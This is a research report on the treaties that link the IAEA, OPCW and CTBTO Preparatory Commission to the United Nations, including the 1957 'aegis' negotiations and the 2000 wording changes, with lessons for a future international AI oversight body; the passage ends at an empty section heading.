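# The agreements that link the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO to the United Nations, and their lessons for an international AI body

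## The three bodies and the ways an organization can be linked to the United Nations

A relationship agreement is a treaty between the United Nations and another international organization that sets out how the two deal with each other. It covers what the organization reports to the UN, whose meetings each side may attend, what information they exchange and how far they coordinate budgets and staff. Three technical bodies that check whether states keep their arms-control commitments have such agreements. They are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The IAEA's agreement dates from 1957 and the other two from 2000.

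People who propose an international body to oversee artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as their model. The founders of such a body would have to decide early how it should relate to the United Nations. What does a technical body gain and give up by being linked to the UN?

### The three bodies

The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and applies safeguards, which are the inspections, material accounts, seals and cameras its staff use to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards originally covered only projects that the Agency assisted and activities that member states asked it to cover, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly expanded their scope by requiring every party without nuclear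 weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

The IAEA has 182 member states. The General Conference admitted the latest, Timor-Leste, in September 2026 (Jornal Económico, *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica*, 2026), and the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) lists it as a member. North Korea is not a member. Under Article IV of the IAEA Statute, a state can join without belonging to the UN, as the Holy See and the Cook Islands have. The IAEA's two policymaking organs are the General Conference, where every member has a seat, and the 35-member Board of Governors (IAEA, 2025). The Board holds most of the power. It approves safeguards agreements, examines the budget and appoints the Director General with the Conference's consent (allAfrica, *Southern Africa*, 2026, a report on Angola's election to one of the African seats). The Board also decides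 whether to report a state's breach to the Security Council.

The OPCW, in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors have had two main tasks: to watch states destroy the weapons they declared, and to visit chemical plants that could make new ones. By the end of 2001, four states had declared some 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and 4,926 industrial and other facilities were subject to the second task, according to the annual report (OPCW, 2002). The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023, so the OPCW's work has shifted to industry and to unresolved cases such as Syria. The OPCW has 193 member states, according to its *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*. The UN also has 193, but Egypt, Israel,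 North Korea and South Sudan are outside the OPCW, while the Cook Islands, the Holy See, Niue and Palestine belong to it without being UN members. All OPCW members sit in the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 members runs the organization's business between sessions and can approve arrangements for verification without going back to the Conference, as the OPCW's *Executive Council* sets out. The permanent staff form the Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General.

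The CTBTO Preparatory Commission, also in Vienna, is building and running the system that will verify a ban on all nuclear explosions. The planned system has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces, and the Commission's data centre passes the results to member states. Its members are the states that have signed the test-ban treaty, 187 of them as of 2025. They make decisions in plenary session, working groups prepare questions of budget and verification, and an Executive Secretary heads the staff.

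The CTBTO is a preparatory body because its treaty is not in force. The General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996, and states began signing it two weeks later. On 19 November the signatories created the Preparatory Commission, with "the status of an international organization", to prepare for the treaty's operation, as the Assembly recalled in *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission* (2000). The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states that the drafters listed as having nuclear reactors or nuclear research have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

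The delay limits how much can be learned from a comparison with the other two bodies. Once the treaty is in force, an Executive Council of 51 states will be able to order on-site inspections and bring urgent cases to the UN. That council does not exist yet, and the Commission can neither inspect a suspected test site nor find a state in breach. It supplies data to governments, which draw their own conclusions. The Commission is commonly called "the CTBTO", although the organization of that name has not yet been established.

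### The UN organs that matter here

The UN Charter gives the Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Unlike the three technical bodies, it can bind every UN member, including states that never joined the relevant treaty. It can impose sanctions and authorize force. The Council is the strongest body to which a verification body can take a violation after using up its own remedies, such as suspending the offender's rights.

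The veto is a voting rule in Article 27 of the Charter. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda, need nine votes from any members. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but it fails if a permanent member votes against it, even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. An abstention by a permanent member doesn't block a decision, although the Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes". The International Court of Justice accepted that reading in 1971. A draft can therefore pass with nine votes in favour and six abstentions. In decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, a state that is party to the dispute is supposed to abstain, but members have seldom applied this rule.

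A permanent member can therefore veto Council action on a report to protect itself or an ally, but it cannot keep the report from reaching the Council, and its vote alone cannot stop the Council from discussing it. The veto does not apply in the technical bodies. The IAEA Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and the OPCW Executive Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. Each member has one vote, including the United States and Russia.

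Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Important questions need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly's resolutions on peace and security are recommendations, which states may ignore, but it has full authority over the UN's budget. It also approved all three relationship agreements. Since 2022, it has met within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council to debate the matter. This puts some pressure on the vetoing state to explain itself but does not overturn the veto.

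The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and is the person the head of a technical body deals with from day to day. Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General can bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten peace. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. If the Secretary-General chose the head of a technical body, the permanent members would therefore have indirect influence over that body. In all three technical bodies, the member states choose the head themselves.

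### Three kinds of link

An organization can have one of three positions in relation to the UN. The closest is to be part of it. The Charter sets up the principal organs, and the Assembly and the Security Council may create subsidiary bodies by resolution. Creating a body this way is quick because no state has to ratify a treaty, but the new body has no legal footing of its own. In 1991 the Council created a commission to disarm Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and gave the nuclear part of the work to the IAEA. A successor commission took over in 1999. In June 2007 a single Council resolution ended both the successor's mandate and the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq. The commission ceased to exist, while the IAEA continued its other work.

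A specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization or the International Labour Organization, has its own treaty, members, budget and governing organs. Article 57 of the UN Charter provides for such agencies, which states create by agreement and give wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, negotiates the terms of each agency's relationship with the UN, and the General Assembly approves them. The Council may then coordinate the agencies' work by consulting them and making recommendations. Under Article 17, the Assembly examines the agencies' administrative budgets in order to make recommendations. These powers do not give the UN control over the agencies; the World Health Organization's members, for example, set its programme and adopt its budget.

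A related organization also has its own constituent instrument and an agreement with the UN, but the agreement does not come under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. The Charter does not define this class, which grew out of practice, beginning with the IAEA. The UN and each organization negotiate the terms of their agreement. The International Criminal Court also has such an agreement.

All three verification bodies are clearly related organizations. None of the agreements came through the Economic and Social Council. For the IAEA, an advisory committee of the Secretary-General negotiated with the Agency's preparatory commission, according to the protocol printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). For the OPCW and the test-ban commission, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to conclude an agreement with the head of each body. Several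 articles of the IAEA agreement also treat "the specialized agencies" as a group that does not include the Agency. Article XII, for instance, recommends close working relations between the Agency's staff and the secretariats of the specialized agencies. When its agreement took effect, the test-ban commission described itself as "an independent organization with its own membership and budget" and said it could now take part in UN meetings in the same capacity as the IAEA and the World Trade Organization (CTBTO, 2000).

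Subject matter explains part of this. Article 57 covers economic and social cooperation, whereas the most important dealings of a body that checks for hidden weapons are with the Security Council. This explanation is weaker for the IAEA, because its work on reactors, medicine and agriculture would fit Article 57 quite well.

Journalists, and sometimes the UN itself, blur these distinctions. A 2001 UN News headline, *Chemical weapons treaty key to global efforts against terrorism, UN agency says*, describes the OPCW as a UN agency, although the UN had just approved an agreement recognizing it as independent. The confusion does more damage in a proposal for a new organization than in a headline, because "a UN agency for AI" could mean either a subsidiary body that the Assembly can abolish or a treaty organization with its own money and inspectors.

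Organizations in the same class can differ in how closely they are tied to the UN, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. Under Article XVI of its agreement, the IAEA, much like a specialized agency, sends its annual budget to the UN so that the General Assembly can make recommendations on its administrative aspects. The OPCW made no such commitment, and the agreement that the Assembly approved in *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition* (2001) requires it only to follow the UN's standard financial practices as far as practicable. Most of what the founder of a new organization would want to know is therefore in the individual articles.

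### When the agreements took effect

| Body | Signed | Approved by the body's members | Approved by the General Assembly | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | No signature required | 23 October 1957 | 14 November 1957 | 14 November 1957 |
| CTBTO Preparatory Commission | 26 May 2000 | Session of 2–5 May 2000 | 15 June 2000 | 15 June 2000 |
| OPCW | 17 October 2000 | 17 May 2001 | 7 September 2001 | Provisionally 17 October 2000; definitively 11 October 2001 |

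The IAEA agreement needed only the approval of the Agency's General Conference and the UN General Assembly, and it took effect once both had approved it. The United Nations (2000) announced on the day the test-ban commission's agreement was signed that the commission had already approved the text, so only the Assembly's vote remained.

The OPCW's route was longer. Its Executive Council allowed the Director-General to sign the agreement for provisional application, so the two sides could work under it immediately. The Conference of the States Parties approved it seven months later (OPCW, 2001). For the agreement to enter into force definitively, each side had to notify the other in writing that it had completed its internal steps. The OPCW's annual report for 2001 gives the date of entry into force as 11 October 2001, and the Assembly welcomed it that December in a further resolution on cooperation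 with the OPCW (2002). The Assembly had approved the agreement on 7 September 2001. An OPCW web page about its agreements instead gives 24 September, the day the UN distributed the printed resolution.

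## A close tie to the United Nations: how the IAEA agreement of 1957 was negotiated

The 1957 agreement places the IAEA "under the aegis of the United Nations", a phrase that neither of the two later agreements repeats. "Aegis" means protection or sponsorship and has no settled legal meaning. The governments and UN officials who drafted the agreement all wanted some tie to the UN, and several wanted a very close one, but they had different reasons and interpreted "aegis" differently.

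### Why they wanted a close tie

In *Atoms for Peace* (1957), Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, describe the Agency as having two jobs. The first was to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which several UN agencies were already working on. The second was to draw nuclear material out of weapons stockpiles, as President Eisenhower had proposed to the General Assembly in December 1953. Shrinking the stockpiles was a step towards disarmament, which the Charter places before the Assembly and the Security Council.

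The Agency would also need help against a state that broke its promises. It could stop assisting the state, suspend its membership rights and ask for the nuclear material back, but Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out that recovering it would depend on the state's cooperation. Stronger measures had to come from the Security Council.

Smaller states had their own reason to want the Agency closely tied to the UN. Eight governments, including the United States, Britain, Portugal and South Africa, wrote the draft Statute of August 1955. States with neither uranium nor nuclear skills, which would make up most of the membership, had no direct part in the drafting until the conference of autumn 1956. Until then they could comment in the General Assembly, where each had a vote. When the Assembly debated the draft in 1955, the Agency's relationship to the UN was one of the main subjects. The Assembly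 then asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to study that relationship with his Advisory Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy.

The Soviet Union pressed hardest for a close tie. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, it sent Washington diplomatic notes from late 1954 demanding that the Agency be closely connected to the UN, and in particular to the Security Council. In October 1955 it proposed that the Council's permanent members also sit permanently on the Agency's Board. Its interest in involving the Council is easy to see, since it could veto the Council's decisions but would have only one of 23 votes on the Board. The drafters of the Statute instead gave the secure seats to the five members most advanced in atomic technology, at that time the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

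### The American proposals and the Secretary-General's principles

The United States wanted a kind of arrangement that the UN already used. Its delegation gave the Advisory Committee a ten-point paper, which the United Nations (1956) issued on 26 March. Under the first point, the UN would recognize the IAEA as "the specialized agency" responsible for the tasks in its Statute, and the IAEA would "function as an autonomous international organization". The Americans put both ideas in one sentence and evidently saw no conflict between them. The specialized agencies already ran their own affairs under agreements of this kind.

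The other nine points dealt with the two organizations' obligations to each other. The Agency would report to the General Assembly and, when appropriate, to the Security Council. It would consider UN resolutions about its work and, on request, report what it had done about them. The Secretary-General could attend Board meetings without a vote. The Agency would help to coordinate its work with that of the specialized agencies and consult the UN about staff. The Assembly could make recommendations on the Agency's administrative budget but not on the rest of its spending.

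The American paper also conceded that the Agency had "certain unusual features", which Hammarskjöld had brought out in a draft of his own study. His finished text, the United Nations' *Study of the question of the relationship* (1956), is dated 2 April, and the UN issued it later that month as General Assembly document A/3122. It set out principles for the agreement, and Bechhoefer and Stein quote the most important one, from paragraph 4 of the study. Most of that principle's wording matches the American text, but where the Americans wrote "the specialized agency", Hammarskjöld wrote "the agency, under the aegis of the United Nations".

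The new phrase avoided the label "specialized agency", which many governments rejected. The Indian delegate to the Advisory Committee later recalled that the Assembly had decided, after a long discussion, not to use it for the IAEA. Even without the label, the agreement of 1957 included nearly all the American points on reports, resolutions, attendance and budgets. The main omission was a reference to Article 48 of the Charter, under which UN members carry out Security Council decisions through the international agencies they belong to.

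In January 1957 the General Assembly authorized the Advisory Committee to negotiate on the basis of Hammarskjöld's principles. It did so without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Authorization for the Advisory Committee established by General Assembly resolution 810 (IX)* (1957). Hammarskjöld, who chaired the Committee, regarded the principles as binding on him and several times rejected wording because it went beyond them.

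The two sides in the negotiation overlapped. The Committee had seven member governments: Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union and the United States. All seven also belonged to the 18-state Preparatory Commission, which negotiated for the Agency. Carlos Bernardes of Brazil was president of the Commission and also spoke for Brazil in the Committee. Only Hammarskjöld and his officials represented the UN alone, and the sharpest disagreements were between them and the governments.

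### Four readings of "aegis"

The Committee went through the draft agreement in a closed meeting on 29 May 1957. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957), nobody proposed a definition of "aegis", and delegates brought the word up to support their arguments on other points.

The Canadian delegate gave the phrase the widest meaning. When the Committee discussed whether the Agency had to put items proposed by the UN on its agenda, he thought it did. In his view, there was "no doubt" that the phrase implied "the over-all authority of the United Nations".

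Hammarskjöld relied on the phrase in the same dispute but drew a narrower conclusion. He argued that an agency under the UN's aegis should accept the kind of formal obligations that the specialized agencies had accepted. Ralph Bunche, one of his under-secretaries, doubted that the UN and the Agency could be equals, given what governments had said in the Assembly. Hammarskjöld accepted no change to the article except a reference to the Agency's rules of procedure, and the Committee approved it.

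To the Indian delegate, the phrase suggested that the Agency would lead on atomic energy only within the UN family, and he concluded that the draft did not need to say more about the Agency's rank. His reasoning is hard to follow, because the specialized agencies, whose rank was in dispute, also belonged to that family.

The Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, held that the IAEA was not a specialized agency because it stood "in a much closer relationship" to the UN than those agencies did. He said governments had chosen the word "aegis" to show how close it was. He argued that the IAEA should therefore have at least as many prerogatives as the specialized agencies, and he supported a draft that would have given it the same standing permission to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions.

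Hammarskjöld used the Agency's close tie to the UN to argue that it should have the duties of a specialized agency, while Emelyanov used the same tie to claim the privileges of one. The UN's lawyer doubted that the Assembly could grant the permission Emelyanov wanted, because the Charter provides it for specialized agencies and the IAEA was not one. If the Committee had fully followed both Hammarskjöld and the lawyer, the Agency would have had a specialized agency's duties but not all of its rights.

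### The quarrel over "primarily"

The Preparatory Commission wanted the UN to recognize the IAEA as "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The draft by Hammarskjöld's staff did not contain "primarily". More of the discussion of Article I on 29 May was about this word than about the rest of the article.

A deputy under-secretary named Hill objected first. He explained that the UN's agreements with the specialized agencies used a standard clause that recognized each agency without defining its responsibilities. The clause was deliberately vague because the agencies' fields overlap, and a definition would add to or subtract from the responsibilities their own constitutions gave them. Hill thought it better to use common sense and qualifications to decide who should carry out each activity.

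Bunche objected more bluntly that neither the Statute nor the principles of 1956 gave the Agency primary responsibility. He argued that the word "primary" would only irritate the specialized agencies, which had already opposed it in talks in Geneva, because it implied that their work came second. He gave the example of teaching atomic subjects in schools, which he considered a matter for UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

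The agencies had atomic programmes to protect. Hill referred to a list of them in a report by the agencies' coordinating committee, which Bechhoefer and Stein summarize. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was promoting the use of radioisotopes in farm research. The World Health Organization (WHO) was working on the health problems of siting reactors and disposing of their waste, and UNESCO planned a conference on training nuclear engineers and scientists. The International Labour Organization (ILO) was preparing codes of practice to protect workers from radiation. Its particular grievance was that the draft Statute allowed the IAEA to set safety standards for labour conditions without explicitly providing for cooperation with the ILO. The agencies had reason to fear for their programmes. Bechhoefer and Stein themselves expected that these might shrink considerably if the UN recognized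 the IAEA in the terms of Hammarskjöld's study, which did not even include the word "primarily".

Most of the governments still wanted the word. The British delegate argued that it correctly described a responsibility that was primary but not exclusive. Bernardes proposed leaving the details to later agreements between the IAEA and each specialized agency, but Bunche replied that the agreement with the UN would shape all of those. The French delegate admitted that the Statute did not justify the word but wanted it anyway, to show that the Agency should be the centre of international atomic work. The United States agreed with Britain and proposed, as a compromise, adding a phrase to protect the rights of the UN "and the specialized agencies".

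Hammarskjöld noted that the majority favoured "primarily" but reserved his own position. On 24 June the Committee and the Preparatory Commission met jointly and approved the whole draft except for that word, according to the protocol that the IAEA printed with the agreement. Hammarskjöld and Bernardes then agreed in an exchange of letters to remove "primarily" and, in return, to put on record a statement that the Agency, as a body created specifically for the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "will have the leading position in this field".

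The United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957), which the Committee sent to the Assembly, uses only the word "responsible". The Assembly noted the letters when it approved the agreement in November, in a resolution printed in the United Nations' *Resolutions Adopted Without Reference to a Committee* (1957). The Agency's General Conference had noted them three weeks earlier.

The settlement mostly favored the specialized agencies. A court could use the letters as evidence of what the two sides meant, but the letters give the IAEA no power to make anyone else stop work. However, the article omits the American phrase about the specialized agencies' rights, and its saving clause, which the Preparatory Commission had proposed, protects only the rights and responsibilities of the UN.

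Later practice looks much like what Hill had recommended. *The IAEA and the UN family*, a 1995 article by Sharma, a member of the Agency's staff, describes a joint division of the IAEA and the FAO. The division was then 30 years old, and the governing bodies of both organizations approved its programmes. The IAEA also issued radiation safety standards together with the FAO, the WHO and the ILO. A UN department prospected for minerals in general, while the IAEA prospected for uranium. The Agency took the lead in its field without the disputed word, so losing it seems to have done little harm.

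The quarrel does show one drawback of a close tie. Organizations that feared the IAEA as a rival had a say in its founding terms, through Hammarskjöld's officials, before it existed. An AI body that negotiated with the UN would probably meet the same resistance from specialized agencies that already work on AI. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the International Telecommunication Union works on AI standards.

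### What Article I binds the Agency to

Article I of the final agreement has four paragraphs. The UN recognizes something about the Agency in the first two, and the Agency recognizes something about the UN in the third. The Agency undertakes to do something only in the fourth.

In paragraph 1, the UN recognizes the IAEA as the agency responsible for international activities concerned with the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "under the aegis of the United Nations as specified in this Agreement" and in accordance with the Agency's own Statute. The paragraph itself imposes no duty on the Agency, so any duty that follows from the UN's aegis has to appear in another article, such as the one on reports. The saving clause at the end leaves the UN free to keep its own atomic bodies. It already had one, its scientific committee on the effects of radiation, which a note to Article XI names as a body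 the Agency may consult.

In paragraph 2, the UN recognizes that the Agency "will function under its Statute as an autonomous international organization". This wording comes almost unchanged from the first of the American points of March 1956, so "autonomous" stayed in the text, though "specialized agency" did not. In practice the UN accepts that the Agency's own organs make its decisions, under rules set by its members. In paragraph 3, the Agency recognizes the UN's responsibilities for peace and security and for economic and social development, but does not promise to obey the UN.

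Paragraph 4, by contrast, contains the heaviest obligation in the article. The Agency promises to follow the Charter's purposes and principles in its work, to act "in conformity with policies of the United Nations" that promote "safeguarded world-wide disarmament", and to keep to any treaties that states conclude under those policies. Yet on 29 May the Committee discussed only whether to insert "Charter" after "purposes and principles of the United Nations", probably in part because Article III of the Statute contains the same duty in nearly the same words. The Agency already owed this duty to its own members, and the agreement extended it to the UN.

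Paragraph 4 requires the Agency to conform to UN policies of the kind it describes. This goes further than Article V of the agreement, under which the Agency only has to consider a UN resolution and the Board may then decide to do nothing. Read literally, paragraph 4 forbids the Agency to act against such a policy even when the policy is set out in an Assembly resolution on disarmament, which the Agency's own member states may ignore.

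Three things narrow the Agency's duty under paragraph 4. First, the Agency has to keep its activities consistent with the UN's disarmament policies, but it doesn't have to carry out whatever task the UN gives it. Second, the disarmament must be "safeguarded", meaning that someone checks it. This mattered in the 1950s because the Soviet Union was calling for a ban on atomic weapons without safeguards. If the Assembly had endorsed such a ban, the Agency could have answered that paragraph 4 didn't cover it. Third, the agreement contains no procedure for finding the Agency in breach. Under Article X, the Agency cannot ask the International Court of Justice about its own relationship with the UN, although the Assembly could.

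It remains unclear whether the paragraph refers to the policies of the Assembly or those of the Security Council, and the two can disagree. For example, the Assembly convened the conference that adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. One could argue that it is an agreement "pursuant to" UN disarmament policy and that the Agency must act in conformity with it. The nuclear-armed members of the Board would surely disagree. An AI body that accepted a similar clause would be promising to follow policies that the UN had not yet written.

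### Whether aegis and autonomy contradict each other

A critic could argue that one of the first two paragraphs of Article I must have no effect, because an organization under someone else's authority is not autonomous.

The final text gives little support to the Canadian delegate's reading about "over-all authority", which would make the contradiction real. The UN's aegis extends only as far as the agreement specifies, and the Agency is autonomous "in the working relationship with the United Nations established by this Agreement". Both paragraphs therefore depend on the same articles. Those articles do not let the UN appoint the Director General, fix the budget, overrule the Board or stop an inspection. The UN receives reports and information, puts items on the Agency's provisional agenda, attends meetings without a vote and makes recommendations. These arrangements place real demands on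 the Agency's time and openness, but its own organs still make the decisions. Sharma also reads the agreement this way, as giving the Agency a special position under the UN's aegis while recognizing its autonomy.

The word "aegis" mattered to the delegates' negotiations because it had an effect while the other articles were still in draft. Hammarskjöld cited it on 29 May to defend his wording on agenda items, and he largely got that wording. Once the articles set out the duties, the word had little further effect.

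The conflict could still arise under paragraph 4 if a majority in the Assembly adopted a disarmament policy that a majority on the Board opposed. The Board could not use its autonomy under the Statute as a reason not to conform, because the Statute contains the same duty. The agreement has no rule for this case and names no one to judge it, so in practice the Board would decide for itself whether the Agency was meeting that duty.

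## Independence from the United Nations: the OPCW and CTBTO Preparatory Commission agreements

The 1957 agreement has no rule for cases where the UN adopts a disarmament policy that the IAEA's Board opposes. The agreements that the OPCW and the test-ban commission signed in 2000 largely avoid this problem because neither body promised to act in conformity with UN policies. The drafters reused much of the 1957 text but replaced the words that tied the IAEA most closely to the UN.

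### Article I in the three agreements

| | IAEA (1957) | OPCW (2000) | Test-ban commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the UN | "under the aegis of the United Nations" | "in relationship to the United Nations" | "an entity in working relationship with the United Nations" |
| Status | "autonomous international organization" | "independent, autonomous international organization" | "standing as an international organization" |
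| Recognized field | Peaceful uses of atomic energy | Comprehensive prohibition of chemical weapons | None |
| Duty towards UN policies | To act "in conformity with" policies on safeguarded disarmament | To act "with due regard to" policies on safeguarded disarmament | To act "with due regard to" policies that further the Charter's purposes and principles |
| Duty towards treaties concluded under those policies | Yes | No | No |

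The OPCW text, which the UN General Assembly approved in 2001, has the same four paragraphs as the IAEA's, in the same order, but paragraph 1 replaces "under the aegis of" with "in relationship to". The new wording doesn't imply that either organization ranks above the other, so a delegate could hardly use it to argue that the UN has overall authority, as the Canadian delegate did with "aegis" in 1957.

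Paragraph 2 adds "independent" to the older "autonomous", which probably changes little in law. The OPCW's own organs would make its decisions with or without the added word, and the paragraph still places the OPCW's independence within the working relationship that the agreement establishes. The paragraph also attributes that independence to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW would keep it even if the agreement with the UN ended.

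The largest change is in paragraph 4. The IAEA has to act in conformity with UN policies on safeguarded disarmament, while the OPCW only has to give them due regard. This means the OPCW may depart from a policy if it has considered it seriously and can explain why. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal read the same phrase in the UN's law of the sea convention in roughly this way, in a case that Mauritius brought against the United Kingdom. If the General Assembly called for a ban on tear gas, for example, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use against rioters, the OPCW would have to consider the call but could go on applying the Convention as it stands. An organization with the IAEA's clause would find the same choice harder to defend.

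The test-ban commission's Article I is shorter and more cautious. In the UN General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission* (2000), the UN recognizes that the commission has the standing of an international organization, the authority to make agreements and any other legal capacity its work requires. The article does not call the commission independent or autonomous, or make it responsible for any field. The treaty reserves verification of the test ban for the future CTBTO, so the UN could not easily have recognized the commission as responsible for it. The commission's duty of due regard is as weak as the OPCW's but covers more subjects, since the Charter's purposes include development and human rights as well as peace.

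The CTBTO Preparatory Commission described itself more boldly in public. Its statement on the day of signature, *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement*, places the commission outside the UN system and counts it, along with the IAEA, among the autonomous organizations responsible for verification.

The agreements keep the OPCW and the CTBTO Preparatory Commission linked to the UN. Both preambles describe the UN as "the principal organization" for international peace and security, and both bodies undertake to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter.

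### Why the wording changed

The decisions approving the two agreements give no reason for the new wording, so one has to infer the reasons from the treaties and the negotiations.

The organizations' founding documents partly explain why the OPCW and CTBTO Preparatory Commission agreements contain no duty to conform to UN disarmament policies. The IAEA's Statute already imposed that duty, and it also listed subjects that an agreement with the UN had to cover, such as the Agency's reports and its handling of UN resolutions. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty impose no such duty. To include it in the new agreements, the UN would have had to ask for a promise that the member states had left out of their own treaties.

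The order of drafting also favoured the OPCW. Hammarskjöld set out his principles in 1956, before the IAEA existed, whereas the OPCW's members wrote their own draft before formally consulting the UN. In July 1999 the Conference of the States Parties endorsed a text from the Executive Council and authorized the Conference's chairman to consult the UN "on that basis", as the OPCW Executive Council recalled in September 2000. UN officials were therefore responding to the OPCW's wording, which may be how "independent" came into the agreement.

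The Chemical Weapons Convention also gave the OPCW more power to act on its own. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No UN organ takes part in that decision. If the Conference finds a breach, it can restrict the offender's rights and recommend collective measures to the other members before anyone turns to the UN.

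Many of the same delegations negotiated the test ban soon afterwards, and an Australian draft treaty of 1994 copied this series of remedies. Patricia Lewis, then director of the Verification Technology Information Centre in London, explained in her chapter of Arnett's *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994) that the series would give members several responses to try before they had to go to the World Court or the Security Council. If those responses failed, the Security Council would have the last word, and a state with a friend among its permanent members would find it easier to escape punishment.

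*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks by a campaigner who reported on them from Geneva, records that an earlier draft of the treaty gave the General Assembly and the Security Council a role in enforcement. The negotiators removed that role because many governments here also feared the veto. The Council's permanent members were the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and might have used it to protect themselves or their allies. The final treaty still allows the CTBTO to bring grave cases to the UN. The removal is the most direct evidence that governments wanted some distance from the Security Council, although it concerns the 1996 treaty and not the agreement that the commission signed four years later.

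### The proposal to give the test ban to the IAEA

Governments also considered doing without a new organization. In June 1993 Norberg, the head of the Swedish delegation, sent a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where the negotiations took place (*Letter dated 3 June 1993 from the Head of the Swedish Delegation*). Under the draft, the IAEA would verify the test ban. It would coordinate the exchange of monitoring data, ask governments about suspicious events and inspect a site if their answers did not settle the matter. It would also monitor non-nuclear explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

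Supporters of the plan pointed to cost and to the overlap with the IAEA's existing work. The Agency already had a headquarters, laboratories and inspectors. Mohamed ElBaradei, an IAEA official who later became its Director General, presented its capabilities to the Conference in February 1994. He mentioned its experience in monitoring airborne radioactivity and its inspections, which ranged in size from a single inspector to a team of 30 in Iraq.

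Hans Blix, then Director General, made the argument in New York that October. According to the UN General Assembly's *Official Records, Forty-ninth Session, 33rd Meeting* (1994), he said that a state that broke a promise not to test would also be breaking its promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Checking one commitment would therefore help to check the other. This is true of states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but not of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which had carried out nearly all the tests and had never promised to keep all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

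Lewis set out the objections. The Agency had little experience interpreting seismic data, the main evidence of an underground test. Governments might send it 100 pages of such data a day, and it could need more offices to handle it, although the plan was supposed to avoid problems such as finding premises. ElBaradei had not addressed how quickly the Agency could respond to an urgent request for an inspection.

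A more basic difficulty was control, because some members of the IAEA Board might never join the test ban, while most parties to the ban would have no seat on it. A government could then face an inspection ordered by states that had not accepted the treaty themselves.

Distrust of the UN came up in a related discussion about whether the new body's staff should be able to start an inspection without a request from a member. Lewis warned that states suspected of seeking nuclear weapons might regard a "UN-family bureaucracy" as more political, and easier to manipulate, than a body that acted on its members' requests. She cited North Korea's relations with the IAEA and Iraq's with the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council had created in 1991 to disarm Iraq. Blix's speech two months later would not have reassured such states, because although he described the Agency as independent,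 he said that it looked to the UN for policy guidance on arms control and that the Security Council relied on it as "the nuclear inspection arm of the United Nations system".

Australia suggested a compromise in which a small separate organization in Vienna would hire the IAEA for some technical, administrative and conference work. By July 1994 this idea was gaining support and the Swedish plan was losing it. In October 1995 only Brazil and Egypt still backed Sweden, according to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), one of Johnson's reports from the talks.

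Governments still considered the IAEA a possible model for the new Executive Council. One proposal would have drawn the Council's members from states on the IAEA Board, which suited many Western governments because it secured places for countries with large nuclear industries. Other governments objected that it discriminated against developing countries and gave states a reason not to reduce their nuclear programmes.

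The negotiators agreed on an independent CTBTO in Vienna, where it could draw on the IAEA's expertise. They also rejected the IAEA's way of filling its Board. As Johnson describes, all five nuclear-weapon states wanted permanent seats on a council that might one day judge them. The final formula spreads 51 seats over six regions. It combines rotation and election with criteria such as nuclear capabilities and budget contributions, and no state can permanently keep another off the Council.

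The rejection of the Swedish plan suggests that governments wanted the parties to a treaty to control the body that verifies it. It is weak evidence that they thought the IAEA too close to the UN, because most of the recorded objections were about who sat on the IAEA's Board and what its staff could do, and an organization with no UN link could have the same faults.

### How the OPCW worked before it had an agreement

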